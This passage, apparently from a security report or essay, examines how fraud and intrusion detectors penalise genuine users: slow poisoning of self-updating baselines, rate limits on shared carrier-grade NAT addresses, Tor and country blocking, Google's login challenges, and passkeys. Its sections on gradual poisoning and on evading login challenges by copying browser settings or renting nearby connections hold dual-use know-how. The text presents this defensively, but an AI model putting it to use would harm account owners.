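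*METANOIA* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for a detector that learns continually from records of how programs, files and connections interact on a computer. The paper acknowledges that retraining on old examples makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning. But when one day of attack data was added to its training, the detector reportedly still caught the corresponding attack well. One day of ordinary attack data is a much easier test than weeks of activity designed to stay just below the alert level, which the state hackers who remained in some American networks for years would have had time to attempt.

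METANOIA does not test mimicry, because earlier work had found that existing attacks of this type failed against similar detectors. The paper attributes their failure to the structure and timing in the records, which an attacker has to reproduce while still achieving something harmful. This supports Wagner and Soto's advice to record more than the order of system calls.

None of these experiments repeats the slow shift of 2009 on a system that monitors the behaviour of employees or customers. The principle probably still applies to any such system that updates automatically, but it is unknown how much activity it would take to mislead a current commercial product.

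### Slow updates and people whose lives change

The simplest defence against gradual poisoning is to give new activity less weight. Suppose the detector in the ten-week example monitors a single employee, and a new job permanently raises her traffic from 100 units to 200. The detector flags her until its alert level reaches 200. The table compares how long that takes with the time a poisoner would need to triple the alert level by keeping traffic at 1.4 times the mean.

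| Weight of each new week | Weeks to triple the alert level by poisoning | Weeks the employee is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 29 | 4 |
| 5% | 56 | 8 |

With a weight of 5%, the poisoner needs more than a year, but the employee faces two months of alerts for doing her job. If the detector discarded flagged activity before each update, it would flag her indefinitely, because all of her new traffic exceeds the alert level and the detector would never learn from it. It would still learn from everything the poisoner sends, since that traffic stays below the alert level.

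Login rules involve the same trade-off. Okta's default compares a sign-in with the user's last 20 successful ones, so a new city becomes familiar after one success. This helps a user who has moved, but a thief who signs in once from a distant city also makes that city familiar.

A score based on a long history adjusts more slowly. In the LinkedIn formula, leaving out the other terms, a provider stops raising a user's score once its share of her logins matches its share of everyone's. If the provider carries 10% of all logins, a customer with nine earlier logins needs one login from her new home to reach that point, and a customer with 90 needs ten. A thief who uses the provider needs the same number, so a long history protects customers from poisoning but also keeps their scores raised for longer after they move.

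A company can estimate the danger before it chooses how quickly its detector updates. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, derives the minimum number of misleading examples an attacker could expect to need against three standard detection methods, and checks the estimates on test data. A company could compare that number with how much activity an intruder could plausibly produce, and update quickly where the intruder's share would be small. Rarely used accounts would get the slowest updates, although their owners may already face a challenge at almost every login, as at Telenor.

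A detector can also keep the original baseline as a fixed reference. In the ten-week example, no single week's increase causes an alert, but by the fifth week the mean is 76% above its starting point. A second rule that flags any mean more than 50% above the original would raise an alert after the fourth week. It would also flag the employee with the new job after the second week, at the 30% weight, just as the ordinary alerts stopped. Someone would then have to find out whether her work had changed, and reset the reference if it had.

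A service can also restrict its baseline to activity that the user has confirmed, for example by passing a challenge. A thief who has the password but cannot pass the challenge then cannot shift the baseline. But if genuine users who have moved house or changed phones cannot pass it either, their baseline never updates and the service keeps flagging their activity as unusual.

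## Shared internet addresses and the users they penalize

A service that keeps a baseline for each account can tell customers apart once they log in. Before then, it often has little more than an IP address to identify them, so many websites count requests and record abuse by address. This works if each address belongs to one person or household, but in much of the world, internet providers put hundreds or even thousands of subscribers behind one address.

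### Why providers share addresses

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, uses 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one for each person alive. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, describes their uneven distribution. Decades ago, the largest blocks went mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Countries that came online later shared a much smaller pool, and by the early 2010s the regional registries had used up their unallocated addresses.

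The long-term answer is IPv6, a newer system with 128-bit addresses, but adoption has been slow. In the meantime, providers use carrier-grade NAT. A home router translates the private addresses of a family's devices into a single address, and the provider's equipment then translates the addresses of many households into one they share. Subscribers do not choose this, and few know about it.

Africa and South Asia have the most internet users per address, and Europe, Australia, Canada and the United States have the fewest. People in poorer countries also depend more on mobile connections, where carrier-grade NAT is common. Location databases misplace many of these same users.

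### A limit that blocks 500 light users

A rate limit caps the number of requests a website accepts from one source in a given time. It slows down programs that copy pages, guess passwords or try to overload the site. For example, a website might allow each IP address 100 requests a minute.

If a site limits each address to 100 requests a minute, a household that makes 10 stays well below the limit. A shared address with 500 subscribers who each make one request a minute exceeds it fivefold. If the site accepts the first 100 requests and refuses the rest, four out of five fail, although each subscriber makes only a tenth as many as the household. If the site instead blocks the address for an hour, all 500 subscribers lose access.

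The same rule lets a scraper on an unshared home connection make 100 requests a minute indefinitely. Someone who rents 1,000 residential proxy exits with separate addresses can make 100,000 requests a minute.

Lists of abusive addresses cause a similar problem. Suppose that 1% of subscribers have an infected device. An address with one subscriber then has a 1% chance of a bad record. For an address with 500 subscribers, the chance that at least one has an infected device is:

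1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A list that adds an address after any abuse will therefore include nearly every shared address. A score based on the proportion of bad traffic is fairer, but it still penalizes people for abuse by others who share their address, as the reputation term in the LinkedIn login score does. Ofcom, Britain's telecommunications regulator, warned in 2015 that blocking one shared address could affect a provider's "entire subscriber base".

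### What Cloudflare found

Giotsas and Fayed work for Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites. In 2025, they reported how the company's systems and customers treat shared addresses. Cloudflare's records do not identify which addresses are shared, so the researchers first had to build a set of known examples.

The researchers used more than 9,000 measurement devices on volunteers' connections. Each device traced the route to its own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the provider was almost certainly sharing the public address. The researchers also looked for terms such as "cgnat" in the names and registration records that providers attach to addresses. Such records can be out of date, so the researchers checked customer and market reports to confirm that the provider used the technology. They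 took VPN and proxy addresses from public directories and from services they subscribed to.

In *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues report 215,770 addresses behind carrier-grade NAT, 179,448 belonging to VPNs or proxies, and 878,560 not shared on a large scale.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart, using a 1% sample of web requests over 24 hours. It looked mainly at how varied the requests from each address were. Thousands of people sharing an address use many different browsers and visit unrelated websites, while a scanning program's requests tend to look alike, even when it sends as many as a town would. Data on neighbouring addresses helped even more, because providers usually set aside large blocks for carrier-grade NAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered. The classifier also used the gap between TCP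 and TLS reply times, which can reveal residential proxies too.

The classifier correctly labelled 98% of the addresses in a test set that had no address blocks in common with the training data. Labelling every address "not shared" would have been right for about 69%. On separate data from a mobile company and a set of proxies, the classifier's accuracy was 96%. Its most common mistake was to label a VPN or proxy as carrier-grade NAT. It may do worse on providers whose address sharing cannot be detected from their records and routes, because it was not tested on any.

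They used the results to compare addresses behind carrier-grade NAT with all others:

| | Carrier-grade NAT | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests that Cloudflare labelled as bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests that Cloudflare labelled as bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| Frequency of rate limiting | About 3 times as high | – |

The medians are almost equal, but the means differ because some unshared addresses carry only bot traffic. Suppose nine addresses each have a bot rate of 4.7% and a tenth, used by a copying program, has a rate of 90%. The median is still 4.7%, but the mean is 13.2%. Shared addresses rarely reach such extremes because ordinary users' traffic dilutes the bot traffic, and most of them had a bot rate below 15%.

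Cloudflare's own bot scores showed no bias against shared addresses, but the rate limits its customers set did. These limits affected shared addresses three times as often as unshared ones, even though a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses came from bots. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many users' requests add up at a shared address. Slides by Giotsas and colleagues support this explanation, since they show that a shared address produced 16 times as many requests as an unshared one.

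The evidence on bot scores is weaker than the evidence on rate limits. It shows how often Cloudflare labelled requests as bots, not how often those labels were wrong, so error rates could differ even where the medians are similar. Cloudflare was also judging a product it sells. The good result does have a plausible explanation, since Cloudflare announced in *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) that it would give its bot detector data on which addresses had many users.

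### What this means for one subscriber

The threefold figure compares addresses, and converting it into a risk for each person requires knowing how many people were using the website when it applied the limit. Suppose that in one day a site limits 1% of unshared addresses and 3% of shared ones. If every subscriber behind a limited shared address is trying to use the site, each has a 3% chance of being affected, three times the risk for a household with its own address. If only one in ten is using it, the chance is 0.3%, less than a third of the household's.

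A household with its own address usually reaches a limit through the activity of its own devices, but a subscriber behind carrier-grade NAT can reach it after one request because of strangers' traffic from the same address.

Cloudflare's data also does not show whether the affected person waited a few seconds, solved a puzzle or gave up. Giotsas and Fayed found that carrier-grade NAT is most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and that African addresses had the most browsers behind them. It is reasonable to infer that users there suffer most, but the study did not report rate limiting by country.

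### Finding shared addresses by their daily rhythm

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Akamai and other institutions have since measured how much of the internet depends on shared addresses. Akamai, like Cloudflare, delivers websites for other organisations. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) identifies such addresses using only the number of requests each address made per hour.

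One household's traffic is erratic because someone may watch a film one night and go out the next. When many households share an address, these variations partly cancel out, leaving a smooth curve that rises by day and falls at night. If subscribers behave independently, the random variation relative to total traffic is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subscribers, so with 75 subscribers it is about 12% of what it is with one.

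The researchers took 72 hours of traffic, from Tuesday to Thursday, and used a Fourier transform to split it into regular waves of different lengths. An address had to pass two tests. Its strongest wave had to repeat every 24 hours, and its three strongest waves, added together, had to reproduce the traffic closely. They measured the fit as:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − reconstructed)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

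Hsu and colleagues call an address "massively shared" if its reconstruction scores above 0.7, where a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a flat line at the mean scores 0. To find out how many subscribers that takes, they added together the traffic of single-subscriber addresses until the total passed the threshold. In one American network this consistently took about 75 subscribers, and in tests across several countries the number ranged from 45 to 160.

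The method is deliberately cautious. It flagged none of the 100 addresses that volunteers described as unshared, and at most 2% of those in two large blocks where an American provider gives each subscriber a separate address. Some of that 2% may have been shared, for example by a business. In Mali, where sharing is likely because people rely on phones and addresses are scarce, all the mobile traffic came from addresses that passed.

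Passing the test does not prove that a provider uses carrier-grade NAT, because company gateways and VPNs also combine many people's traffic. An AI search tool also passed, because it fetched pages when people asked it questions, so its traffic followed their daily rhythm. However, internet providers accounted for 82% of the massively shared traffic.

In July 2025, 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, and they produced 41.1% of Akamai's IPv4 requests. The average shared address therefore made about 43 times as many requests as the average unshared one. A website that blocks the few busiest addresses could easily shut out a large part of its audience.

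Hsu and colleagues summarise the variation as 1–3% of active addresses carrying 25–54% of IPv4 traffic, "depending on the country". The range probably describes continents, because their figures for some countries are far higher:

| Country | Active IPv4 addresses that are massively shared | IPv4 traffic from those addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 62% | 97% |
| Guatemala | 44% | 97% |
| Nicaragua | 39% | 97% |

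In Africa and Asia, more than half of IPv4 traffic came from massively shared addresses, compared with 32% in North America and 29% in Europe. Mobile networks produced about two thirds of the shared traffic from African internet providers. In Nigeria, 83% of IPv4 traffic was massively shared, and 92% of that was mobile.

Massively shared addresses also produce a growing share of IPv4 traffic, up from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. Among internet providers, the share grew by 11 percentage points in Asia and nearly 9 in Africa, but by less than one in Europe. A rule that treats each address as one user is therefore becoming less accurate, particularly in Asia and Africa.

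### Websites that refuse Tor users

Researchers had documented years earlier the harm that shared addresses caused users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Tor passes each connection through three volunteers' computers, and the website sees only the address of the last one, called the exit. In 2016, more than 2 million people used Tor each day through about 900 exits, according to *“Do you see what I see?” ask Tor users* on Bentham's Gaze. That is an average of about 2,200 daily users per exit.

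In *Do You See What I See?*, Khattak, Fifield and colleagues tried to connect to almost every IPv4 address, both through Tor and over ordinary connections. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted an ordinary connection refused one from Tor. The researchers also requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit, and 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor users.

Some operators blocked Tor deliberately, which is easy because lists of its exit relays are public. In other cases, an automatic filter reacted to one person's abuse and shut out everyone else using the same exit relay. Subscribers behind carrier-grade NAT also face being blocked for someone else's abuse, though they did not choose to share an address.

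Later studies found more unequal treatment because they looked beyond blocked home pages. According to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, a 2017 study by Singh and colleagues found a rate of about 25% once the researchers also tried to log in. The bachelor's thesis *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor* found that 25.8% of the top 1,000 sites treated Tor users worse on the home page, and 31.7% did so once three more pages were included. It also counted sites that gave Tor users an old or different version of a page. The gap between these figures and Khattak's 3.67% therefore doesn't show that blocking has become seven or eight times as common.

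Micallef and colleagues (2026) collected 119 reports of problems from people using Tor's browser. Lantern notes that several websites that appeared broken loaded normally in Firefox. Other users met puzzles that repeated endlessly, or that never loaded and so permanently blocked them from the site. The reports show how a challenge can lock users out, but not how often this happens, because people sent them in when something went wrong.

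### Websites that refuse whole countries

Some operators go further and block every address in a country. Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions*, began with a colleague's experience in Ghana. Several shopping and travel sites blocked her partly or completely, and PayPal asked for a code that it had sent to her phone in the United States.

The researchers tested 7,081 web addresses from connections in the United States, Pakistan and three African countries. They kept only sites that always worked from the United States and always failed in the same way from Pakistan or from the African countries. They then checked each site by hand and traced the route to it to rule out censorship along the way. Of the 42 sites unavailable in Pakistan, they confirmed that 14 were blocking users themselves. In the African countries, they confirmed this for 13 of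 19. Many of the sites that refused Pakistani users were in India, so security was probably not the only motive.

These numbers are small, but the researchers designed the test so that it would sooner miss cases than report false ones. They also warned against calling the results discrimination, because their measurements could not distinguish prejudice from a necessary precaution or a mistake in the settings.

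In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) tested access from 177 countries to about 8,000 popular sites, looking for the standard pages that content delivery companies show to blocked visitors. Three sites blocked the median country, and 71 blocked Syria. In a larger sample of sites that used these companies, 4.4% blocked at least one country.

The researchers connected through Luminati, a residential proxy company. A fraudster in a blocked country can use the same kind of service to get around the block, while an honest shopper there on an ordinary connection sees an error page.

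Newer figures are higher but mostly reflect politics. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 286 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked Russian users, according to Lantern's summary of a study by Ramesh and colleagues. A study of Cuba, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Scale of Geoblocking by Nation*, found that 546 of 10,000 sites were blocked there, and 88% of those showed no explanation. That study is mainly about American sanctions, and McDonald and colleagues also found the most blocking in sanctioned countries. Nobody has published a recent worldwide count of sites that block countries purely for security.

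### Why operators block by address

Operators have practical reasons to filter by address. They can do it before a visitor logs in and before the request uses much server capacity. Filtering needs no cooperation from the visitor and stops the many unsophisticated attackers. Some operators also filter because they must comply with sanctions.

Blocking a whole country can save a business money if fraud there costs more than genuine sales earn. Suppose a small shop receives 25 orders a month from one country. Twenty are genuine and earn £10 each, and five are fraudulent and cost £100 each. Blocking the country would save the shop £300 a month. Afroz and colleagues found operators making this kind of argument, along with complaints that some regions cost more to serve.

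But if the shop instead pays £2 to check each order and catches four of the five frauds, it earns £200, loses £100 and spends £50, leaving a profit of £50. The 20 genuine customers also keep their access. Blocking is still attractive to an operator with no time to check orders. The Conversation's *The web really isn't worldwide* gives convenience as one reason for blocking, because shutting out a country can be easier than fixing a vulnerable system.

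### Limits that allow for sharing

The most direct alternative is to count requests per account. In the earlier example, each of the 500 subscribers would have a separate allowance of 100 requests a minute and would use 1% of it. But this only works after login, so a service still needs some limit on visitors who have not logged in. An attacker may also be able to open many accounts, and per-account limits fail against slow password spraying.

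Another option is to raise the limit for addresses that many people share, but an abuser behind the same address benefits too. The table uses the 500 subscribers who make one request a minute each.

| Limit for the shared address | Effect on the subscribers | Requests a minute left for an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Four in five requests fail | None |
| 600 | No effect unless their traffic grows by more than a fifth | 100 |
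| 2,500 | No effect until their traffic is five times as high | 2,000 |

A limit of 600 leaves the abuser about as much room as a private address would, but the subscribers could exceed it on a busy evening. A limit of 2,500 protects them but gives the abuser 20 times as much room. Criminals who use a residential proxy behind carrier-grade NAT would get the same benefit. Cloudflare planned in 2021 to raise its customers' limits automatically by a "conservative" factor. The threefold difference found in 2025 suggests that the increase was too small or did not reach enough addresses.

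To set such limits well, a website needs to know how many people share an address. In May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published a way for providers to declare this. *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026) specifies a file in which a provider lists each block of addresses and the number of subscribers who share it. In the paper's example, 4,000 subscribers share a block of 256 addresses, or about 16 per address, so a website could allow each address roughly 16 times the normal number of requests.

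Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest network could overstate its number of subscribers to escape a limit. A provider can sign its file to prove that it controls the addresses, but the signature does not prove that the number is true. A website could check the declared number against the variety or daily rhythm of the traffic. Europe's regional registry has added a field for the new files to its database, but Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how widely providers will adopt the files.

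IPv6 removes the shortage because a provider can give every home its own block of addresses, but it has reached the most affected users slowly. In Africa, less than 20% of massively shared IPv4 traffic came from networks where users also had IPv6, compared with about half worldwide. Of the largest African providers that Hsu and colleagues examined, 79% showed no working IPv6 connections.

Websites can also recreate the problem under IPv6 by grouping addresses too broadly. If a provider gives each home a /64 block and a website applies its limit to the larger /48 block, up to 65,536 homes share one allowance. Some providers also share IPv6 addresses even though they have plenty. One large American provider sent 47% of its IPv6 traffic from massively shared blocks, nearly all of it from mobile phones.

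## Google's login challenges and the genuine users who fail them

A website that knows only a visitor's IP address can do little more than slow them down or turn them away. Once someone has typed the right password, the service can ask for further proof instead. Google adopted this approach early. According to iTnews' *Google kills account hijacks with statistics*, a Google engineer said the company asked some simple questions if a login came from, for example, "a country oceans away" from the last one.

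The harm from false alarms depends on how many genuine users cannot answer the login challenge. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Google and dates from 2017 and 2018.

### From a high score to a lockout

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by Google researchers, describes how Google challenged logins that its software scored as suspicious. The software chose the strongest challenge that the account's owner could probably solve. If a phone was linked to the account, Google offered only challenges that needed the phone, such as tapping "Yes" on a prompt or typing in a code from a text message. If no phone was linked, it used a code sent to a backup email address or, failing that, questions such as where the user last logged in.

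Google did not let someone who failed a challenge switch to a weaker one, because thieves would have done the same. A genuine user who failed might have had to wait until they got back to a device or network that Google recognised.

Suppose a woman loses her phone on holiday and tries to read her email on the hotel's computer. The foreign address and unfamiliar computer raise her risk score, so Google asks her to prove she has her phone. She knows her password, her backup address and where she last logged in, but Google doesn't ask about those unless its software has detected that the phone is no longer in use. The trip and the lost phone make her look suspicious and take away her means of proving who she is. Anyone who moves, travels or replaces a device runs some risk of this, so the people a detector flags are probably less able than average to pass its challenges.

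### How each challenge performed

Doerfler and colleagues examined 14 login challenges. Their attack data included 300,000 login attempts by automated bots, 50,867 challenges shown to phishers (who steal passwords with fake login pages) and 453 shown to attackers targeting a particular victim. Their data on genuine users consisted of 1.2 million challenges in four equal sets. One set came from an experiment in which Google challenged random users on a device or network it already knew. Another came from users whose device and network were both unfamiliar. The other two covered users with two-factor authentication and users recovering an account.

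The table shows the nine challenges that Google used at login. A dash means that there were too few cases.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Genuine users who passed, familiar | Genuine users who passed, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 35% | 38% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 45% | 62% |
| Code from the phone's settings | 100% | 100% | – | 13% | 9% |
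| Code to the backup email address | 100% | 92% | – | 22% | 5% |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% | 48% | 66% |
| Name the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 64% | 65% |
| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | – | 62% | 77% |
| Security question | – | 93% | – | 37% | 48% |
| Code to any phone | 100% | 45% | – | 43% | 42% |

Some of the attack figures come from small samples. For example, the 79% for targeted attacks has a margin of error of 26 percentage points.

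The pass rates for familiar users probably understate how many could have passed. Google let these people skip the challenge after five seconds and admitted them even if they answered wrongly, so they had little reason to look for their phone. People on unfamiliar devices had a reason to try, and 38% of them still failed the text-message challenge. Some of those who failed may have been thieves that the researchers could not identify.

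Most genuine users who failed a phone challenge gave up or looked for another option rather than typing the wrong code. Of those who entered a code from a text message, 93% to 98% got it right. Google's *New research* (2019), a blog post about the study, reports that 38% of users in an experiment did not have access to their phone when challenged, and that 34% could not recall their secondary email address. Even people who had turned on two-factor authentication, and so expected to need their phone, failed about a fifth to a quarter of phone challenges.

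The question about the last login location did almost nothing to distinguish phishers from genuine users. Phishers passed it 90% of the time, more often than genuine users did, partly because genuine users gave up more often. When they did answer, phishers were right 92% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% for genuine users. Phishers can use a fake login page to ask victims where they usually log in, then give Google the same answer.

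The high figures for phone challenges show only how well the challenges stopped phishers whom the country check had already flagged, because every challenge in the phishing data followed a login from a country that was new to the victim's account. A thief who rented a connection near the victim might never have faced a challenge. Google's software also stopped challenging a thief who had got in once, just as it would stop challenging an owner who had moved.

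### How many genuine users got back in

Doerfler and colleagues also followed all logins to Google for a month to see who eventually succeeded.

| Situation | Logged in during the same session | Logged in within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Password only, familiar device or network | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Two-factor authentication, familiar device or network | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Login challenge, unfamiliar device and network | 47.8% | 97.3% |
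| Account recovery, familiar device or network | 49.7% | 93.8% |

They conclude that challenged users eventually get in about as often as people who need only a password. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who can go home and log in from a known computer, although a week is a long time to be without email.

The detector described at the beginning flagged 9,999 genuine logins to catch 90 hijacks. If each genuine login belonged to a different person and Google's rates applied, about 5,200 people would fail to get in at the first attempt, and 270 would still have no access after a week, three times the number of hijacks caught. The real figure would be lower than 270, because the 2.7% who stayed out in Google's data include some thieves and some people who did not try again that week.

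Success rates could also differ widely between groups despite the high average. Suppose 95% of challenged users have a stable phone and a home computer, and 99% of them get in within a week. If only 65% of the others do, the overall rate is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 65% = 97.3%, the figure Google reported. Doerfler and colleagues warned that pass rates probably differ by region but gave no breakdown. No large service appears to publish failure rates by country, income or age, so outsiders cannot tell how uneven the results are.

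The closest later figure comes from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords, described below). In October 2025 it reported that, at several companies, 63% of sign-ins without passkeys succeeded. These were ordinary sign-ins by email link, text message and similar methods, so the figure does not show whether suspected users now do better than in 2018.

### What triggers a challenge

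Services rarely disclose what makes a login suspicious, so researchers have tested them from outside. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, created 224 accounts under 28 invented identities at eight services. Between December 2017 and March 2018, software imitated each identity's normal browsing from Cologne for 20 sessions. The researchers then logged in again and changed one thing at a time, starting with the IP address.

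| Login from | Google | Amazon | LinkedIn | GOG.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New address in the same building | – | – | – | Challenge |
| Another provider in Cologne | Email alert | – | – | Challenge |
| Frankfurt | Email alert | – | – | Challenge |
| Paris, Oregon or the Tor network | Challenge | Challenge | Challenge | Challenge |

Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud did not challenge anyone just because their IP address had changed. GOG.com, a games shop, apparently accepted only addresses it had seen before, so customers could face a challenge at home whenever their internet provider assigned them a new one.

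The researchers next tried all 31 combinations of changes to address, browser, language, time and screen size. Google challenged a login from a Frankfurt address when the browser and the time also changed. For the time change, the researchers logged in just after midnight with the computer's clock set to Mexican time. LinkedIn challenged a Frankfurt login if any one other feature changed. Google, LinkedIn and Amazon did not challenge a Frankfurt login when everything else stayed the same, although each browsing session had started without stored cookies. A thief who copied the victim's browser settings and rented a connection elsewhere in Germany would therefore probably have passed at all three.

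Facebook challenged only two accounts, both with 40 to 50 friends and a lot of contact with other users. Wiefling and colleagues suspected that Facebook protected only users it considered important. They also found that Facebook's challenge page displayed the user's full phone number, which a thief could have used to call the victim and ask for the code. Facebook fixed this within two days.

### Unequal treatment and misleading messages

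In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) retested Google, Amazon and Facebook in late 2022 with 14 accounts. At Google, the result depended on how they had created the account. On public Wi-Fi, Google challenged the two accounts created on a desktop computer, where sign-up had required a phone number. It did not challenge the three created on an Android phone without a number, even those to which the researchers had later added one. Because the two groups differed in both device and phone number at sign-up, the test cannot show which mattered.

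This pattern held in most of the location tests. When a login appeared to jump to another country instantly, Google again challenged only the desktop accounts. When the researchers allowed enough time for the journey, it challenged most accounts of both kinds. An impossible-travel check should do the opposite for the phone accounts, although with five accounts the order of the tests could explain the result.

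During the location tests, Google let the user of an account with no recovery information log in with a code sent to a phone number that had never been linked to the account. Any thief with a phone could pass that test. When the researchers later put a SIM card from a different provider into the phone, Google refused access to the same account because it had no way to verify the owner. A real user who could not return to the old SIM card or another trusted connection would have been locked out permanently.

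Amazon sometimes asked the user to retype the password and solve a puzzle, which does not stop someone who has stolen the password. Facebook either admitted the user or refused outright. It refused every login from another continent and told the user that the correct login details were wrong. This may keep a thief from learning that a stolen password works, but it also leaves a genuine traveller retyping the correct one. Facebook also blocked two of the test accounts altogether. The accounts used fake identities, so Facebook may have been reacting to that as well as to the change of location.

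Real users can also struggle to find out why they were locked out. Thomas Fahey of San Francisco lost access to his Google account after resetting his password on two devices at once, according to ABC7 News' *Password woes plague San Francisco man after getting locked out*. Fahey said he had answered everything correctly and could only guess that using two devices had raised suspicion. He used the account for his job search and to store files.

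### People without a stable phone or number

Homeless people are especially likely to fail a challenge, because many log in on public computers and cannot rely on a phone. *Tough Times at Transitional Homeless Shelters* (Sleeper, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) draws on 2015 interviews with 15 residents and three staff members at shelters near San Francisco. Sixteen of the 18 described a need for shared or public devices. Two residents had lost access to a second factor, and one of them could not get into his email because he had stopped paying his phone bill. He was locked out by two-factor authentication he had turned on himself, not by a suspicious login score, but he would also have failed a challenge sent to the same number.

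Maggie Engler's New Public article *The people who get locked out under ‘zero trust’* describes a man, called George under a changed name, who failed a risk-based challenge when he tried to read his email at a public library. He was living partly in a shelter and partly in a tent in Austin, Texas. The provider flagged the login as suspicious and sent a code to his phone, which could not receive texts at the time. The article also describes a woman who could not open an online bank account because her husband had taken their shared phone to work. Engler points out that people who use shared computers face more challenges because their IP address keeps changing.

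Public Libraries Online describes a library user, John Doe, whose codes went to his former girlfriend's phone. He knew his password but could not read a message from a possible employer. The name may mean the case is a composite. The evidence about travellers is also anecdotal. In Business Insider's *That Time When Google's Extra Password Security Locked Me Out*, a journalist could not get a code because she had no phone signal. The researcher in Ghana whose experience prompted the study of blocked regions had the same problem when PayPal sent a code to her phone in the United States.

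These cases show how lockouts happen but not how often. *Navigating Security and Privacy Threats in Homeless Service Provision*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a hypothetical lockout. The researchers interviewed 12 people who had experienced homelessness and eight who worked with them. One of their illustrated scenarios, written to prompt discussion, features a student who could lose access to his bank account if someone loses the phone he shares with others.

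Surveys suggest that many people could end up in this position. UCSF's *Cell phones without annual plans offer limited help* (2018) found that only about 6% of the older homeless adults it studied had an annual phone contract, and about a third had a current email account. Public Libraries Online quotes a Pew finding that 44% of lower-income smartphone users had cancelled or cut off their service because of the cost.

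Migrants face a related problem when they change SIM cards, because they usually get a new number while the service keeps sending codes to the old one. The new network can also trigger the challenge, as it did in Makowski and Pöhn's SIM card test. Simko (2022), whose research included refugees in the United States, argues in *Humans and Vulnerability During Times of Change* that periods of change make people vulnerable partly because of how designers build security tools. None of these studies measures how many migrants lose their accounts this way.

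Requiring a second factor at every login would be worse for many of these people. In *Verify It's You* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono), 65 participants found risk-based checks easier to use than two-factor authentication and safer than a password alone. Someone with an unreliable phone benefits from unchallenged logins if the service recognises their computer.

### Passkeys and sessions tied to a device

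A passkey replaces both the password and the service's guess about who is typing it. When a user sets one up, the phone or computer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, sends the public key to the service and keeps the private key secret. At each login, the service sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The service checks the signature with the public key. It never receives the private key, so a thief who breaks into the service cannot steal it there.

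A passkey's signature does not depend on the browser's fonts or screen size, or on where and when the user logs in. Copying the victim's browser profile or renting a connection in the victim's street therefore doesn't help a thief, and the owner can log in from an unfamiliar place or at an unusual hour. The browser also uses each passkey only on the site it belongs to, so a fake login page cannot collect a signature that works on the real one.

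The private key does not protect a session that has already started, which is why thieves steal session cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains Google's defense, known as DBSC. When a session begins, a security chip in the computer creates a key pair whose private key cannot leave the machine. The website gives the browser a cookie that soon expires, and issues a new one only if the browser proves that it still has the key. If each cookie lasts ten minutes, an attacker who buys a stolen one a few hours later, as a Genesis customer might have done, cannot use it.

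Google made the system available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026. By late May it was on by default for Google Workspace customers and available to people with personal accounts, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure.

DBSC also does not protect the login itself. If a thief logs in with a stolen password and passes the challenge, the new session is tied to the thief's own computer. Google is working on a version that would tie sessions to a key the service already trusts. Malware that remains on the victim's computer may also be able to use the session there without copying the cookie.

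Passkey adoption has been fast but uneven. In the FIDO Alliance's 2025 figures, 93% of accounts at the contributing companies could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. Compared with other methods, passkey sign-ins succeeded more often (93% of the time, 30 percentage points higher) and took less time (8.5 seconds rather than 31.2). The comparison probably overstates the advantage of passkeys, because people who had set one up may have had newer devices and more experience. The alliance also exists to promote passkeys.

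About 5 billion passkeys were in use by May 2026, up from the more than 3 billion reported in Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*. The FIDO Alliance (2026) surveyed 11,000 consumers in ten countries and found that 75% had enabled at least one passkey, but only 49% used them regularly when available. Megan Shamas, the alliance's marketing chief, called the move from rollout to habitual use "a work in progress".

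### Account recovery brings the old checks back

People lose phones and forget passwords, so a service has to offer some way back into an account, and a thief can use it too. If a bank accepts a passkey but lets anyone who has lost it log in with a password and a text message, the thief will choose the second route. The account is then only as secure as that route, and the bank again has to decide whether the person logging in looks like the owner.

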